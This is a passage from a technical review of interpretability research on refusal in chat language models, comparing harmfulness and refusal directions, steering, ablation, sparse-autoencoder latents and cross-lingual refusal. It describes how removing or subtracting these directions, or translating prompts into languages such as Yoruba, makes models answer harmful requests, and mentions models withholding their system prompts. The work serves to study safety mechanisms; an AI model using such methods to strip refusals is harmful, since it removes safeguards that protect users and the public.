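Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, first reported that steering along a harm direction reversed 33% of replies in Qwen 2.5 14B and 23% in Llama 3.1 8B. A companion paper by the same author, *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026), describes a control on the Llama model to measure how many replies change when a random vector of the same size is added instead. The control used 100 items and 20 random directions, with vectors half as long as the activation in one run and equally long in another.

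The harm direction reversed no replies at either size. It pushed the model towards calling requests safe, the opposite of what it should have done. The random directions almost eliminated the model's preference for either answer, which reversed many replies where that preference had been slight. At the 95th percentile, they reversed 61% of these at the smaller size and 83% at the larger. Counting reversed replies therefore can't show that a direction of this size represents harm, and the rerun did not support the 23% result for Llama. Reblitz-Richardson did not rerun the test on Qwen.

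This doesn't directly refute Zhao and colleagues, who used Llama 3 instead of Llama 3.1 and added the difference in means at its natural length. But it exposes a weakness in this kind of test. A disruptive vector could turn some "No" answers into "Certainly" and some "Certainly" answers into "No", as the harmfulness direction did in Qwen2. Comparing the results with those of the refusal direction only partly guards against this problem, because the researchers applied the two directions to different tokens.

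### Directions for separate kinds of harm

In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues fitted a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction for each risk category in CatQA, a collection of harmful questions sorted by type, and compared them across categories. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with the harmfulness directions for the other categories, compared with 0.89 for the equivalent refusal directions. Harmfulness directions varied by category in all three models, but less in Llama 2 than in the two newer ones.

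So the directions look considerably more universal at the template than at the end of the instruction. Some of this difference may come from the tokens themselves. Reblitz-Richardson measured how many dimensions the activations effectively use at each position, with a quantity called the participation ratio:

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal axis. The ratio is 10 if ten axes share the variance equally, and 1 if a single axis has all of it. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the ratio was 8.6 at the template token used to read refusal and 42.4 at the last token of the request's content.

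With so few effective dimensions, even unrelated directions tend to align. Random directions with the same spread as Qwen 2.5's activations at the template token had a 95th-percentile cosine similarity of 0.42. If Qwen2 is similar, 0.89 is still far above chance, but part of the gap between 0.89 and 0.6 could come from having fewer effective dimensions. Sampling noise could also contribute, since averages over more varied activations are less precise.

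Steering results also provide some support for the cosine similarities. Zhao and colleagues put harmful requests about hate, harassment and violence into the reversed-answer task and subtracted harmfulness directions derived from different categories. The steering succeeds if Qwen2 outputs "No", meaning that the request could not cause harm.

| Harmfulness direction subtracted | "No" answers at the best layer |
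|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 100% |
| Adult content | 100% |
| Average over all categories | 52% |
| Political campaigning | 32% |

The direction for political campaigning is a useful control. If any harm-related vector disrupted the model enough to change its answer, this one should have done better than 32%. The comparison would be stronger if the vectors had equal lengths, which the method doesn't guarantee. Dataset labels need not match the model's own groupings, as the full transfer from adult content illustrates. The average direction did worse than the one for adult content, so pooling categories doesn't always produce a direction that works for each of them. All four results come from one model and one category of test requests.

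The researchers also built a detector that classifies a request by which centre it lies closer to at the last instruction token. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, the Qwen2 version correctly classified only 21.5% of sexual content and 39.5% of hate. The Llama 2 version reached about 82% on both, which fits the finding that Llama 2's harmfulness directions are more alike. Adding a small number of harmful examples from the dataset raised the Qwen2 version above 83% in every category. But those examples share the dataset's style as well as its topics, and many of its texts aren't clear instructions, so the poor initial scores may reflect the change of format more than any difference between kinds of harm.

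### What refusal draws on in four models

If harm and refusal are separate, how much does the decision to refuse depend on harm? Reblitz-Richardson studied this in OLMo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and GPT-OSS 20B, an OpenAI reasoning model that writes a chain of thought before answering. The main alternative to harm was broader moral content, the information that also lets a model judge whether a story describes right or wrong conduct.

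The causal test used pairs of closely matched requests with different moral content. In one pair, the first request is for help embezzling from an employer and the second is for help handling the employer's money honestly. While the model processed one request, Reblitz-Richardson replaced part of its activations with those from the other and measured how far the score along the refusal direction moved. Reblitz-Richardson then repeated the swap using only the components along directions that distinguish moral from neutral text. If this partial swap moves the refusal score as far as the full one, those directions carry everything the decision depends on. For comparison, Reblitz-Richardson also measured a score for moral judgement at the same template token as the refusal score.

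The table gives each partial swap's effect as a share of the full swap's effect.

| Model | Refusal, moral directions | Moral judgement, moral directions | Refusal, one harm direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 24% | 66% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 79% | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54% | about 66% | 38% |

In OLMo, increasing the number of moral directions from three to sixteen left the effect on refusal at roughly a quarter, while the effect on moral judgement rose from 46% to 66%. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo depends on harm and not on the rest of the moral content. That conclusion may be too strong, because the single harm direction accounts for only a third of the full effect, and most of what moves refusal remains unidentified. The paper's direct estimate of the gap between refusal and judgement, based on 42 pairs, also has a confidence interval that includes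 zero.

Llama's refusals draw on broader moral content. The moral directions moved refusal about as much as judgement, and considerably more than the harm direction did. The Llama figures come from layer 12 because Llama's decision seems to be fixed by layer 16, the layer used for the OLMo figures in the table. At layer 12, OLMo's figures are 43% for refusal and 53% for judgement, so the two models differ less at the same layer than they do in the table.

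Ablation separately supports the result on Llama. Removing the refusal direction lowered Llama's refusal rate from 90% to 47.5% and its accuracy on moral judgements from 75% to about 60%. Removing random directions of the same size left accuracy near 75%. In OLMo, the refusal rate fell from 57.5% to zero while accuracy rose slightly.

The result for Qwen is inconclusive. Its refusals draw on more than the one harm direction, but with only 19 pairs, the gap between refusal and judgement could be anywhere from −4 to 25 percentage points. For GPT-OSS, the evidence that harm drives refusal is only correlational. During the chain of thought, its refusal direction had a cosine of 0.49 with the harm direction and 0.13 with the direction for moral content unrelated to harm. At the last instruction token, the cosine with harm was 0.977, but the two directions were computed from overlapping sets of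 prompts, so they could hardly have differed. The claim that harm drives refusal in two models therefore rests on one partial causal result and one correlation.

### One refusal after several judgements

A model can have the same refusal direction for two categories of harm even when their harmfulness directions differ. Suppose that activations at the last instruction token centre on (0, 0) for harmless requests, (1, 0) for fraud and (0.6, 0.8) for hate speech. The harmfulness directions for fraud and hate speech then have a cosine of 0.6, as in Qwen2. Suppose also that later layers add one fixed refusal vector at the template tokens whenever a request's activation lies more than 0.5 from the harmless centre. The two categories then have identical refusal directions.

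Subtracting fraud's harmfulness vector moves fraud requests to (0, 0), and the model answers them. The same subtraction moves hate speech requests to (−0.4, 0.8), which is still 0.89 from the centre, so the model refuses them. Removing the refusal vector at the template tokens stops the model from refusing either. Researchers who measure activations at different tokens could therefore correctly report either category-specific directions or a universal one.

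The evidence for this arrangement in real models is uneven. Zhao and colleagues tested transfer between categories only for the harmfulness directions. For the refusal directions they report only cosine similarities, which don't establish causal transfer. A shared refusal could also draw on one general signal of harm, as Reblitz-Richardson proposes for OLMo, or on many kinds of moral content, as in Llama. If detecting harm and refusing are separate steps, the link between them can fail, as it seems to in languages where a model detects harm but answers anyway.

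A comparison of refusal directions therefore needs to specify the token and layer and include refusals with different causes, since harmful requests from several categories may all trigger the same response to harm. Joad and colleagues compared eleven kinds of refusal and found cosine similarities much lower than 0.89, which suggests that the agreement among CatQA's risk categories does not extend to refusals in general.

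## Refusals of different kinds compared

Chat models also refuse harmless requests. A text-only model may decline to transcribe a recording, and a cautious model may decline to give legal advice. A direction that controls refusal in general would have to control these refusals too. Joad and colleagues compared them with refusals of harmful requests in three chat models (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B).

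### Eleven sets of prompts

The researchers assembled eleven sets of prompts from four benchmarks. SORRY-Bench supplied four of them: hate speech, help with crimes, inappropriate topics and unqualified professional advice. Five came from CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model should not simply carry out. One of the CoCoNot sets contains harmful requests, and the others contain:

- humanizing requests, which treat the model as a person
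- unsupported requests, which need an ability the model lacks, such as handling audio
- incomplete requests, which leave out something the model needs
- indeterminate requests, which are too ambiguous to answer

The last two sets came from XSTest and WildGuardMix, a safety dataset with labelled prompts. For each set, the researchers computed a difference in means from 32 prompts that call for a refusal and 32 harmless ones. The harmless prompts came from WildGuardMix for ten of the sets and from XSTest itself for the XSTest set.

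Joad and colleagues used XSTest's unsafe prompts, which resemble its harmless ones, as the refused side of the comparison. This gives another direction for harmful requests, though the safe and unsafe prompts are closely matched in wording. Their name for the set, "over-refusal", is misleading because it means needless refusal of harmless requests.

They did fit a true over-refusal direction in a separate experiment, using refused harmless prompts minus answered harmless prompts. In Gemma, its cosine with the usual direction (refused harmful minus answered harmless) was only about 0.1. Noise probably doesn't explain the low value, because over-refusal directions fit on separate halves of the data had an average cosine of 0.77 with each other. Either refusing a harmless request involves something different from refusing a harmful one, or the usual direction mostly represents harmfulness. The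 result is hard to reconcile with Zhao and colleagues' finding in other models that refused harmless prompts had moved to the refused harmful side by the last template token.

### How far apart the directions lie

Joad and colleagues describe cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 as typical, but that range covers very different pairs of directions. When they clustered Gemma's directions by similarity, the seven sets about harm or professional boundaries formed a safety group, and the humanizing, unsupported, incomplete and indeterminate sets formed another. The averages of the published cosines within and between these groups are as follows.

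| Pairs of directions | Number of pairs | Mean cosine | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both from SORRY-Bench | 6 | 0.81 | 0.73 to 0.92 |
| Both in the safety group | 21 | 0.71 | 0.39 to 0.92 |
| Both in the non-safety group | 6 | 0.64 | 0.46 to 0.80 |
| One from each group | 28 | 0.42 | −0.06 to 0.72 |

The refusal directions for hate speech and crime are nearly the same, with a cosine of 0.92. This agrees with the high similarity that Zhao and colleagues found between refusal directions for different categories of harm. The low cosines are mainly between safety refusals and other kinds of refusal. The lowest is between the XSTest and incomplete sets.

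Even the cross-group average of 0.42 may be too high, because most of these directions partly reflect differences between benchmarks. For nine of the eleven, the refused prompts come from SORRY-Bench or CoCoNot and the harmless ones from WildGuardMix. Only the WildGuardMix and XSTest directions compare prompts from a single benchmark. These two have an average cosine of 0.18 with the four non-safety directions, compared with 0.51 for the other five safety directions. CoCoNot's harmful set, the only safety set from the same benchmark as the four, is closest to them, at 0.64.

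Joad and colleagues point out that the clusters don't match the benchmarks, since CoCoNot's harmful set falls in the safety group. This shows that the type of request matters more than its source. The source may still affect the angles, and the gap between 0.18 and 0.51 suggests that the effect is large.

### Sampling noise and topic

Thirty-two prompts per side is a small sample. To measure the noise, Joad and colleagues repeatedly drew 32 refused and 32 harmless prompts from the same category and compared the resulting directions. The average cosine was between 0.95 and 0.99 in every category. The figure is somewhat inflated for hate speech and advice because SORRY-Bench has only 50 prompts in each, so any two samples of 32 share at least 14.

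A larger test avoids most of this overlap. The researchers computed one direction from almost 12,000 refused harmful prompts and 8,000 answered harmless ones, then computed directions from 100 small samples of the same pool. The small-sample directions had an average cosine of 0.96 with the full one. If their errors are independent, two small-sample directions should have a cosine of about 0.96² ≈ 0.92 with each other. Real activations are evidently far less noisy than those in the earlier illustration, which assumed equal scatter in every coordinate, and noise can't account for cosines of 0.4.

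Topic is harder to rule out. Joad and colleagues had a language model label the subject of every refused prompt without seeing which set it came from, then grouped the labels into 18 subjects. The largest, violence and weapons, made up 12% of the prompts. Politics and law appeared in all eleven sets, and technology and health each appeared in ten. So no set is about a single subject, but two sets can cover the same subjects in very different proportions, and a difference in means would include that imbalance.

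In another test, a language model rewrote the 32 refused prompts from a set to keep their subject but invite a different kind of refusal. The researchers built a new direction from the rewritten prompts, added it to Gemma's activations and recorded the reasons Gemma gave for refusing 50 harmful requests.

| Rewriting of the prompts | Reason counted | Without steering | With the new direction |
|---|---|---|---|
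| Safety to capability | capability | 6 of 50 | 26 of 50 |
| Safety to underspecified | unclear request | 14 of 50 | 11 of 50 |
| Safety to unsupported medium | capability | 6 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Underspecified to safety | safety | 26 of 50 | 33 of 50 |
| Capability to safety | safety | 26 of 50 | 31 of 50 |
| Unsupported medium to safety | safety | 26 of 50 | 30 of 50 |

The first row is good evidence that the kind of refusal can change the direction while the subject stays the same. The last three rows show shifts of only four to seven replies and lack the most useful comparison, steering with the direction from the original prompts. The experiment also measures the wording of refusals, not the angles between directions, so it doesn't show how much of the gap between 0.42 and 1 comes from subject matter.

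### What steering changes

Joad and colleagues added each direction to the models' activations and ran 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The unsteered model should refuse half the prompts in each group. At the main steering strengths, Gemma refused at least 92% of each group with every direction. Llama and Qwen behaved similarly with most directions. The main exception was the incomplete direction. With it, Llama refused 65% of harmful prompts and 70% of harmless ones, while Qwen refused 50% and 47%, no more than expected without steering.

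When a model refuses nearly everything, two directions can't differ in how much refusal they cause, so differences appear only at lower strengths. The table shows some of the results for Gemma, with strength in the study's units.

| Direction added | Strength | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 30 | 98% | 66% |
| Hate speech | 30 | 98% | 65% |
| Humanizing | 30 | 95% | 38% |
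| Humanizing | 60 | 100% | 66% |
| Unsupported | 30 | 91% | 38% |
| Unsupported | 60 | 95% | 69% |

At a strength of 30, the crime direction caused far more refusals of harmless prompts than the humanizing direction did. At twice the strength, the humanizing direction produced almost the same rates as crime. This is what one would expect if each direction contained a different amount of one common refusal direction. If a direction of length 1 has cosine $c$ with the common one, adding it at strength $\alpha$ moves the activations along the common direction by

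$$\alpha c$$

A direction with half the cosine then needs twice the strength for the same effect. These intermediate rates are stronger evidence for a shared control than the saturated rates, because they could have come out differently.

Steering doesn't always raise refusals of harmful and harmless prompts equally. At a low strength in Llama, the crime direction raised refusals of harmful prompts from 44% to 60%, but of harmless ones only from 26% to 31%. Some of the apparent similarity among the eleven directions therefore comes from steering so strongly that the model no longer distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones. The measured starting rates also differ from the 50% that the design should produce, so it is safer to compare the directions with each other than with that figure.

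The wording of the refusals changed more clearly with the direction. In an illustration with a request for help stealing from an old lady, the humanizing direction produced a reply that an AI isn't capable of stealing. The incomplete direction produced a reply that the request wasn't understood, and the advice direction added a disclaimer about not being a lawyer. A judge model classified the replies to 25 harmful prompts per direction. In Gemma, all the replies under the humanizing and unsupported directions cited the model's own limitations, and 76% under the incomplete direction treated the request as unclear. Most safety directions produced mainly moral or safety reasons.

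The pattern is weaker in the other models. Under the humanizing direction, safety was the most common reason for refusing for both Llama (48%) and Qwen (64%). Under the incomplete direction, Qwen didn't refuse in 60% of cases.

These findings also depend on what counts as a refusal. Joad and colleagues used WildGuard, a classifier that matched 96% of the labels on which three human annotators agreed. The annotators disagreed about replies that ask for more information or mention a limitation before helping, and WildGuard tends to label these as refusals. For example, it counted a request for more detail about a friend's tastes as a refusal to recommend a restaurant. The incomplete direction produces many replies of this kind, so it may partly control asking for clarification rather than declining to help.

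### Removing one direction at a time

Joad and colleagues also removed each direction and measured the share of previously refused requests that the model no longer refused. The share was small for most of the eleven directions. In Gemma, it was 14.1% for the crime direction and no more than 4% for the others. In Qwen, it was much higher for three directions, at 59.5% for CoCoNot's harmful set, 48.3% for crime, and either 73.5% (main results) or 91.8% (detailed results) for XSTest.

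A direction that the researchers describe as a mixture of all eleven sets overturned 87.1% of refusals in Qwen, 69.5% in Llama and 81.1% in Gemma. They conclude that refusals of different kinds share a substantial core, which the mixture captures but the separate directions miss.

The paper's detailed results don't match that description. The 87.1% for Qwen comes from a direction fitted only on WildGuardMix. The figures for Llama and Gemma are the best of five attempts with a specially filtered sample. Directions from an even mixture of the eleven sets did much worse on average.

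| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of the eleven single-set directions | 6.5% | 19.5% | 1.3% |
| The single-set direction from WildGuardMix | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Another direction fitted only on WildGuardMix | 87.1% | 60.5% | 75.8% |
| Even mixture of all eleven sets, mean of five samples | 35.0% | 37.9% | 45.8% |
| The paper's "mixed" direction | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

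The direction from the even mixture beats the typical direction from a single dataset, but by a much smaller margin than in the headline figures. It also does worse in every model than a direction from WildGuardMix alone. A direction's effectiveness therefore does not come from covering many kinds of refusal.

The two WildGuardMix directions each use 32 refused and 32 harmless prompts, but the researchers selected the prompts differently. Removing one direction overturned 1.8% of Gemma's refusals, while removing the other overturned 75.8%. Even among random samples of the same mixture, the results for Qwen ranged from 16.8% to 63.8%. The effect of ablation evidently depends on details of the direction that can differ between samples even when their cosine similarity is high.

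The weak single-set directions are therefore little evidence on whether hate speech and fraud have separate mechanisms. A direction can be used to test transfer to another category only if it controls refusal in its own. The hate speech direction overturned one of 227 refusals in Gemma, so it can't have stopped many refusals of hate speech either.

This also resolves an apparent contradiction in the paper. Joad and colleagues write that safety refusals collapse when "the safety-derived direction" is removed, but in their table the WildGuardMix single-set direction overturned only 2.5% of Gemma's refusals in the seven safety sets. These seem to be different directions. Joad and colleagues don't name the one behind the collapse, but after its removal Gemma refused only about 5% of the prompts in those sets. That closely matches the result for the second WildGuardMix direction, which overturned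 95.7% of Gemma's refusals there.

The second WildGuardMix direction is the better test of causal transfer because it works on the kind of request used to fit it. Those fitting prompts all come from a safety dataset, so the direction's effect on the four non-safety sets shows how far a harm-based direction transfers.

| Model | Safety refusals overturned | Non-safety refusals overturned |
|---|---|---|
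| Qwen 7B | 92.4% | 75.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.5% | 53.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 95.7% | 25.0% |

One direction controls nearly all the safety refusals in Gemma and Qwen, across hate speech, crime, inappropriate topics and the other safety categories. It also controls many of the non-safety refusals in Qwen, but few in Gemma. The Llama figures are less reliable because the test seems to include prompts that a Qwen model refused, some of which Llama may have answered without any intervention. That would explain why even Llama's weakest direction appears to overturn 14% of refusals.

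The surviving non-safety refusals don't necessarily involve a separate refusal mechanism. Even a model with no tendency to refuse can't transcribe a recording it never received. If it says so, WildGuard may well count the reply as a refusal. This problem doesn't arise with harmful requests, because the model can usually answer them. A fair comparison would need a separate category for replies that truthfully state a limitation.

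### Two reasons for refusing the same kind of question

Prompts matched in topic and form avoid some of these problems. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared safety refusals with refusals for lack of knowledge. They built 213 groups of four questions, each with one question of either kind and an answerable version of both. One group asks for the phone numbers of:

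- a character in a novel that doesn't exist, which the model can't know
- the Library of Congress, the answerable version of that question
- a named woman in the user's apartment building, which would invade her privacy
- the building's management office, the answerable version of that question

The researchers used Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and a version of each that they had trained further on both kinds of refusal. They kept only groups in which all six models refused and answered as intended. At the layer where the two refusal directions agreed most, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79. For two newer models, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, it was 0.78 and 0.72.

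These cosines are well above the cross-group average of 0.42 in the comparison of eleven sets. Matched topics and the choice of the best layer may each partly explain the difference. The two studies also cover different kinds of refusal, since not knowing a fact differs from being unable to handle audio.

The controls may also have introduced some of the similarity. In the example, both refused questions are about a person and both answerable ones are about an institution. The instructions for writing the controls favoured public institutions for both kinds of question, so this difference probably recurs throughout the data and raises the cosine.

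Son and colleagues also split each direction into a common part and a specific part. They report that the common part has a length of 0.92 to 0.95 when the whole direction has length 1, and conclude that it dominates. But their common direction lies exactly midway between the two, so its share follows from the cosine $c$ alone:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}$$

A cosine of 0.70 gives 0.92. Even two perpendicular directions would give 0.71, so the decomposition adds no evidence beyond the cosine.

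Classifiers transferred better from safety refusals to missing-knowledge refusals than in the other direction. A classifier trained to distinguish safety refusals from their controls was 80 to 86% accurate on the questions about missing knowledge. One trained on missing knowledge was only 58 to 63% accurate on safety, where guessing would give 50%. The gap appeared in all six models, in the two newer ones, and in a second set of 125 matched examples based on XSTest.

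They infer that safety refusals depend more on what the two kinds of refusal share. A badly placed threshold, as in the earlier two-dimensional example, could also produce some of the gap. Classifiers separated missing-knowledge refusals from their controls with about 95% accuracy, compared with 82 to 86% for safety refusals. If missing-knowledge refusals lie further from their controls along the shared direction, a threshold fitted to them would be too high for many safety refusals. Or the missing-knowledge classifier may mostly detect invented names, which the safety questions don't contain.

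The two kinds of refusal differed most in the last layers. When Son and colleagues translated the directions there into the words they promote, the common part promoted words such as "sorry" and "regret". The difference between the directions separated "presently" and "based" from "illegal" and "privacy". They call this pattern "commit-then-specify" because the model first commits to refusing and later specifies the reason.

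Their measurements fit that order for the wording of the reply, but the model must have distinguished the causes earlier. The classifiers' lopsided transfer was already present in early layers, and a model can hardly decide to refuse a request for a private phone number without first representing something about privacy. The late divergence may reflect preparation to state a reason that the model already represents in another form.

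Adding either direction made the models refuse more answerable questions, strongly in the retrained Llama model and only slightly in the retrained Gemma model. Son and colleagues found good evidence of geometric agreement and some evidence of predictive transfer. They did not test whether removing the safety direction stops refusals for missing knowledge, so they did not establish whether both kinds of refusal depend on one direction.

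### Shared and specific latents

Two directions with a cosine of 0.5 could differ in thousands of small ways or in a few recognizable ones. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) helps determine which is the case. It is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned features, called latents, from a large dictionary. Each latent has its own direction in the residual stream, and researchers can often guess its meaning from the texts that activate it.

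For each set of prompts, Joad and colleagues ranked the latents in Gemma by how much more often they fired on refused prompts than on harmless ones. They then compared the top 1,000 of 16,384 latents across the sets. Most were the same in all the sets, while a smaller number, which the researchers associate with particular topics and styles, appeared in only one or a few. On this account, the eleven directions differ because they combine many of the same latents in different proportions.

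The size of the core, meaning the latents common to all eleven lists, is uncertain. The paper reports 878 such latents at layer 9, but its pairwise comparisons for that layer include two lists with only 787 latents in common. The number common to all eleven can't exceed the number common to any two. The figures for the other two layers have the same inconsistency. Going by the pairwise comparisons, the core could contain at most 731 to 787 latents, depending on the layer.

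Much of the remaining overlap may come from how ties are broken rather than from refusal. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), Khindkar and Povarova used a layer-20 SAE from the same collection, in which only about 91 latents fire on a typical activation. With so few firing at a time, fewer than 1,000 latents may fire more often on refusals in a small set of prompts. The rest of each list would then be latents tied at zero, and a fixed tie-breaking rule could put the same ones in every list.

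The ten highest-ranking latents avoid this problem. At the highest strength, adding the average of their directions raised Gemma's refusal rate to 71–100% on harmful prompts and 65–100% on harmless ones, depending on the set. Random latents had much weaker effects.

The meanings of the latents are less certain. GPT-4 labelled them separately for each dataset, using the prompts that activated them most. It called one latent "Malware and doxxing requests" when shown prompts about crime and "Translate/Transcribe Attached Media" when shown unsupported requests. Joad and colleagues take this as a sign that latents mean different things in different contexts. But a label based only on prompts about crime will nearly always mention crime, whatever the latent represents.

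Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the core and the tail causally in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used the seven CatQA harm categories for which the models refused more than 80% of requests. For each category, they collected latents aligned with the refusal direction, then kept the 20 with the largest estimated effect on the start of the reply. All the categories shared seven of the 20 latents in Gemma and ten in Llama.

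They then changed the common latents while holding the category-specific ones at their normal values, and vice versa. Changing the common latents produced harmful answers much more often in every category, and had a stronger effect than changing the latents specific to the category under test. In Llama, changing the specific latents alone did very little.

The specific latents still influenced refusal by acting on the common ones. Suppressing the specific latents reduced the activity of the common latents at the end of the prompt by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, while suppressing many more random latents reduced it by 5% and 19%. Yeo and colleagues conclude that the specific latents represent kinds of harm and that the common ones carry out the refusal. This fits the separation of harm from refusal that Zhao and colleagues found by other means.

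However, the method made a common core easier to find. Every candidate latent had to align with a refusal direction, so latents for a particular harm were less likely to enter the comparison. A latent also counts as "specific" if it is missing from even one of the seven lists. The causal result is more convincing than the count, because the selection did not guarantee that seven or ten common latents would affect refusal more than the rest.

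### Harmful requests and questions about the model

CatQA's categories are all kinds of harm. Khindkar and Povarova looked for separate components in two more distant kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B: refusals of harmful requests and refusals to reveal the model's instructions, such as its system prompt. They fitted a linear classifier to separate each kind from ordinary factual questions. At layer 20, the two classifiers' directions had a cosine similarity of 0.252.

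The figure is a rough estimate because it comes from only ten prompts of each kind. For harmful requests, the classifier's direction had a cosine of 0.68 with the difference in means from the same prompts. If two methods give such different directions for one category, part of the angle between the categories may also come from the method. In the smaller Gemma 2 2B, the corresponding cosine was 0.28.

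The ablation results are stronger evidence of separate components. The researchers switched off the 250 latents most characteristic of each kind of refusal and counted how often the model still refused.

| Latents switched off at layer 20 | Harmful requests refused | Questions about the model refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Those for harmful requests | 55% | 100% |
| Those for questions about the model | 95% | 35% |

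Each intervention mainly affected its own category, and switching off random latents changed neither rate. The test sets had only 10 to 20 prompts, but a few odd replies are unlikely to explain differences of this size.

For questions about the model, however, switching off these latents mostly changed how the model withheld information and rarely led it to disclose more. A judge model classed 65% of the original replies as formal refusals and 35% as deflections, which avoid the question without openly declining. After the ablation, 40% were formal refusals, 50% were deflections and 10% were neither.

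Khindkar and Povarova next added the difference in means for harmful requests to the model's activations during questions about its instructions. Gemma still refused more than 80% of the time, but its refusals used the language of safety. The rate of words and phrases from a harm-related list rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, while adding random vectors of the same size gave rates of 1.13 to 2.16. When asked for its safety guidelines, the steered model replied that it couldn't provide information that might harm others. This controlled result supports the finding of Joad and colleagues that directions affect the style of refusal, though the word list also includes stock phrases such as "I cannot provide".

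The reverse intervention had a smaller effect. Adding the direction for questions about the model to harmful requests raised phrases such as "as an AI" from 0.21 to 2.75 per 100 tokens. This increase of about 2.5 is roughly a third of the 7.8 from the first intervention, although the paper calls the effect an order of magnitude weaker. The difference is hard to quantify because the two word lists also differ in length and in how often their phrases normally occur.

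The two kinds of refusal were less separate in later layers. At layer 31, switching off the latents for harmful requests also made the model more willing to answer questions about itself. Many of the most active latents there concerned apologies and warnings, whereas those at layer 9 concerned procedures and chemical reactions. Khindkar and Povarova interpret the differences between layers as evidence for two distinct refusal circuits. But one would also expect separate effects in the middle layers and overlapping effects near the output if two detectors fed a single process for producing refusals.

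## Moving the direction from one language to another

Translating a prompt changes its words but mostly keeps the request, unlike switching from fraud to hate speech or from a harmful request to an impossible one. Comparing translations therefore isolates the effect of language on refusal. Wang and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) conclude that a model refusing the same request in two languages, such as English and Thai, uses the same direction both times, as long as it reliably refuses harmful requests in both.

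### The same prompts in fourteen languages

Wang and colleagues built their dataset, PolyRefuse, by taking the harmful and harmless English prompts that Arditi and colleagues used and translating them all with Google Translate into thirteen more languages, which span seven language families and seven writing systems.

Each language has 572 harmful test prompts. The researchers translated the models' replies back into English and used WildGuard to classify them as refusals or answers. These are the compliance rates of three unsteered chat models:

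| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| French | 2.3% | 12.4% | 1.9% |
| Spanish | 2.4% | 8.7% | 2.6% |
| Italian | 2.6% | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| Dutch | 3.0% | 16.1% | 1.7% |
| German | 3.5% | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Russian | 3.8% | 9.6% | 2.6% |
| Arabic | 6.1% | 16.3% | 3.8% |
| Polish | 9.1% | 12.4% | 2.4% |
| Thai | 10.0% | 21.0% | 4.5% |
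| Chinese | 11.9% | 14.9% | 3.1% |
| Japanese | 25.0% | 22.2% | 5.4% |
| Korean | 29.2% | 23.4% | 7.9% |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 74.0% | 56.6% |

Yoruba, a West African language, differs greatly from the other languages in all three models. Some of that gap may come from translation errors, since a garbled request may no longer read as harmful. To check the translations, the researchers translated them back into English and scored how closely they matched the original meaning, up to a maximum of 100. Dutch scored 91, Thai 82 and Yoruba 72, the lowest of the eleven languages they list.

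The boundary of "safety-aligned" is loose. Wang and colleagues highlight compliance rates above 10%, but they class only Yoruba as misaligned. With a 10% cutoff, Qwen would be safety-aligned in only four of the fourteen languages. Those four would not include German, Chinese or Thai, which the researchers later use as examples of safety-aligned languages. In practice, their claim covers languages in which a model refuses at least about 70% of harmful requests.

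### Which prompts enter each direction

The researchers fitted a direction in each language with the method of Arditi and colleagues, again using 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. They first dropped harmful prompts that the model did not lean towards refusing.

They measured this leaning with a refusal score. For each language they listed the tokens that typically open a refusal, such as "I" in English or "Ich" in German. If $P$ is the total probability the model gives to those tokens as the first word of its reply, the score is

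$$\log P - \log(1-P)$$

It is negative when $P$ is below one half, and prompts with negative scores did not enter the training set.

The filter keeps refusal in the fitted direction, but it can also make languages look more alike than they are. Suppose the English refusal direction lies along the first of two coordinates, and the model refuses a prompt in any language when its first coordinate exceeds 2. Harmless prompts are at (0, 0). In a weaker language, harmful prompts centre on (1, 3), with a standard deviation of 1 in the first coordinate, and the second coordinate represents a feature specific to that language. The model then refuses only 16% of the harmful prompts in that language.

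A direction fitted on all the harmful prompts in that language is (1, 3), which has a cosine of 0.32 with the English direction. If we keep only the prompts that the model refuses, their average first coordinate is about 2.5, so the fitted direction becomes (2.5, 3) and the cosine doubles to 0.64. The cosine rises because the filter selects the prompts that look most like English ones along the axis that matters for refusal, even though the model is unchanged.

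In German or French the filter removes few prompts, so it can't explain much of the agreement among languages where the model nearly always refuses. It matters for languages like Yoruba, where it would remove most harmful prompts and leave few to fit a direction on. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) extends PolyRefuse to 23 languages, with 260 harmful training prompts in each. If Llama leaned towards refusing 17% of these, the share it refuses in the test set, about 44 would survive the filter, well short of 128. The true number could be higher, because the refusal score is only a rough proxy for refusing and many helpful replies also begin with "I".

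### Removing and adding the direction

In their first experiment, Wang and colleagues removed the English refusal direction from the activations of Yi, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models and gave them harmful prompts in all fourteen languages. Compliance rose sharply in every safety-aligned language and in every model, including Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 14B, which already refuse well in most languages. It also rose in Yoruba, from 57% to 87% in Gemma 2 9B.

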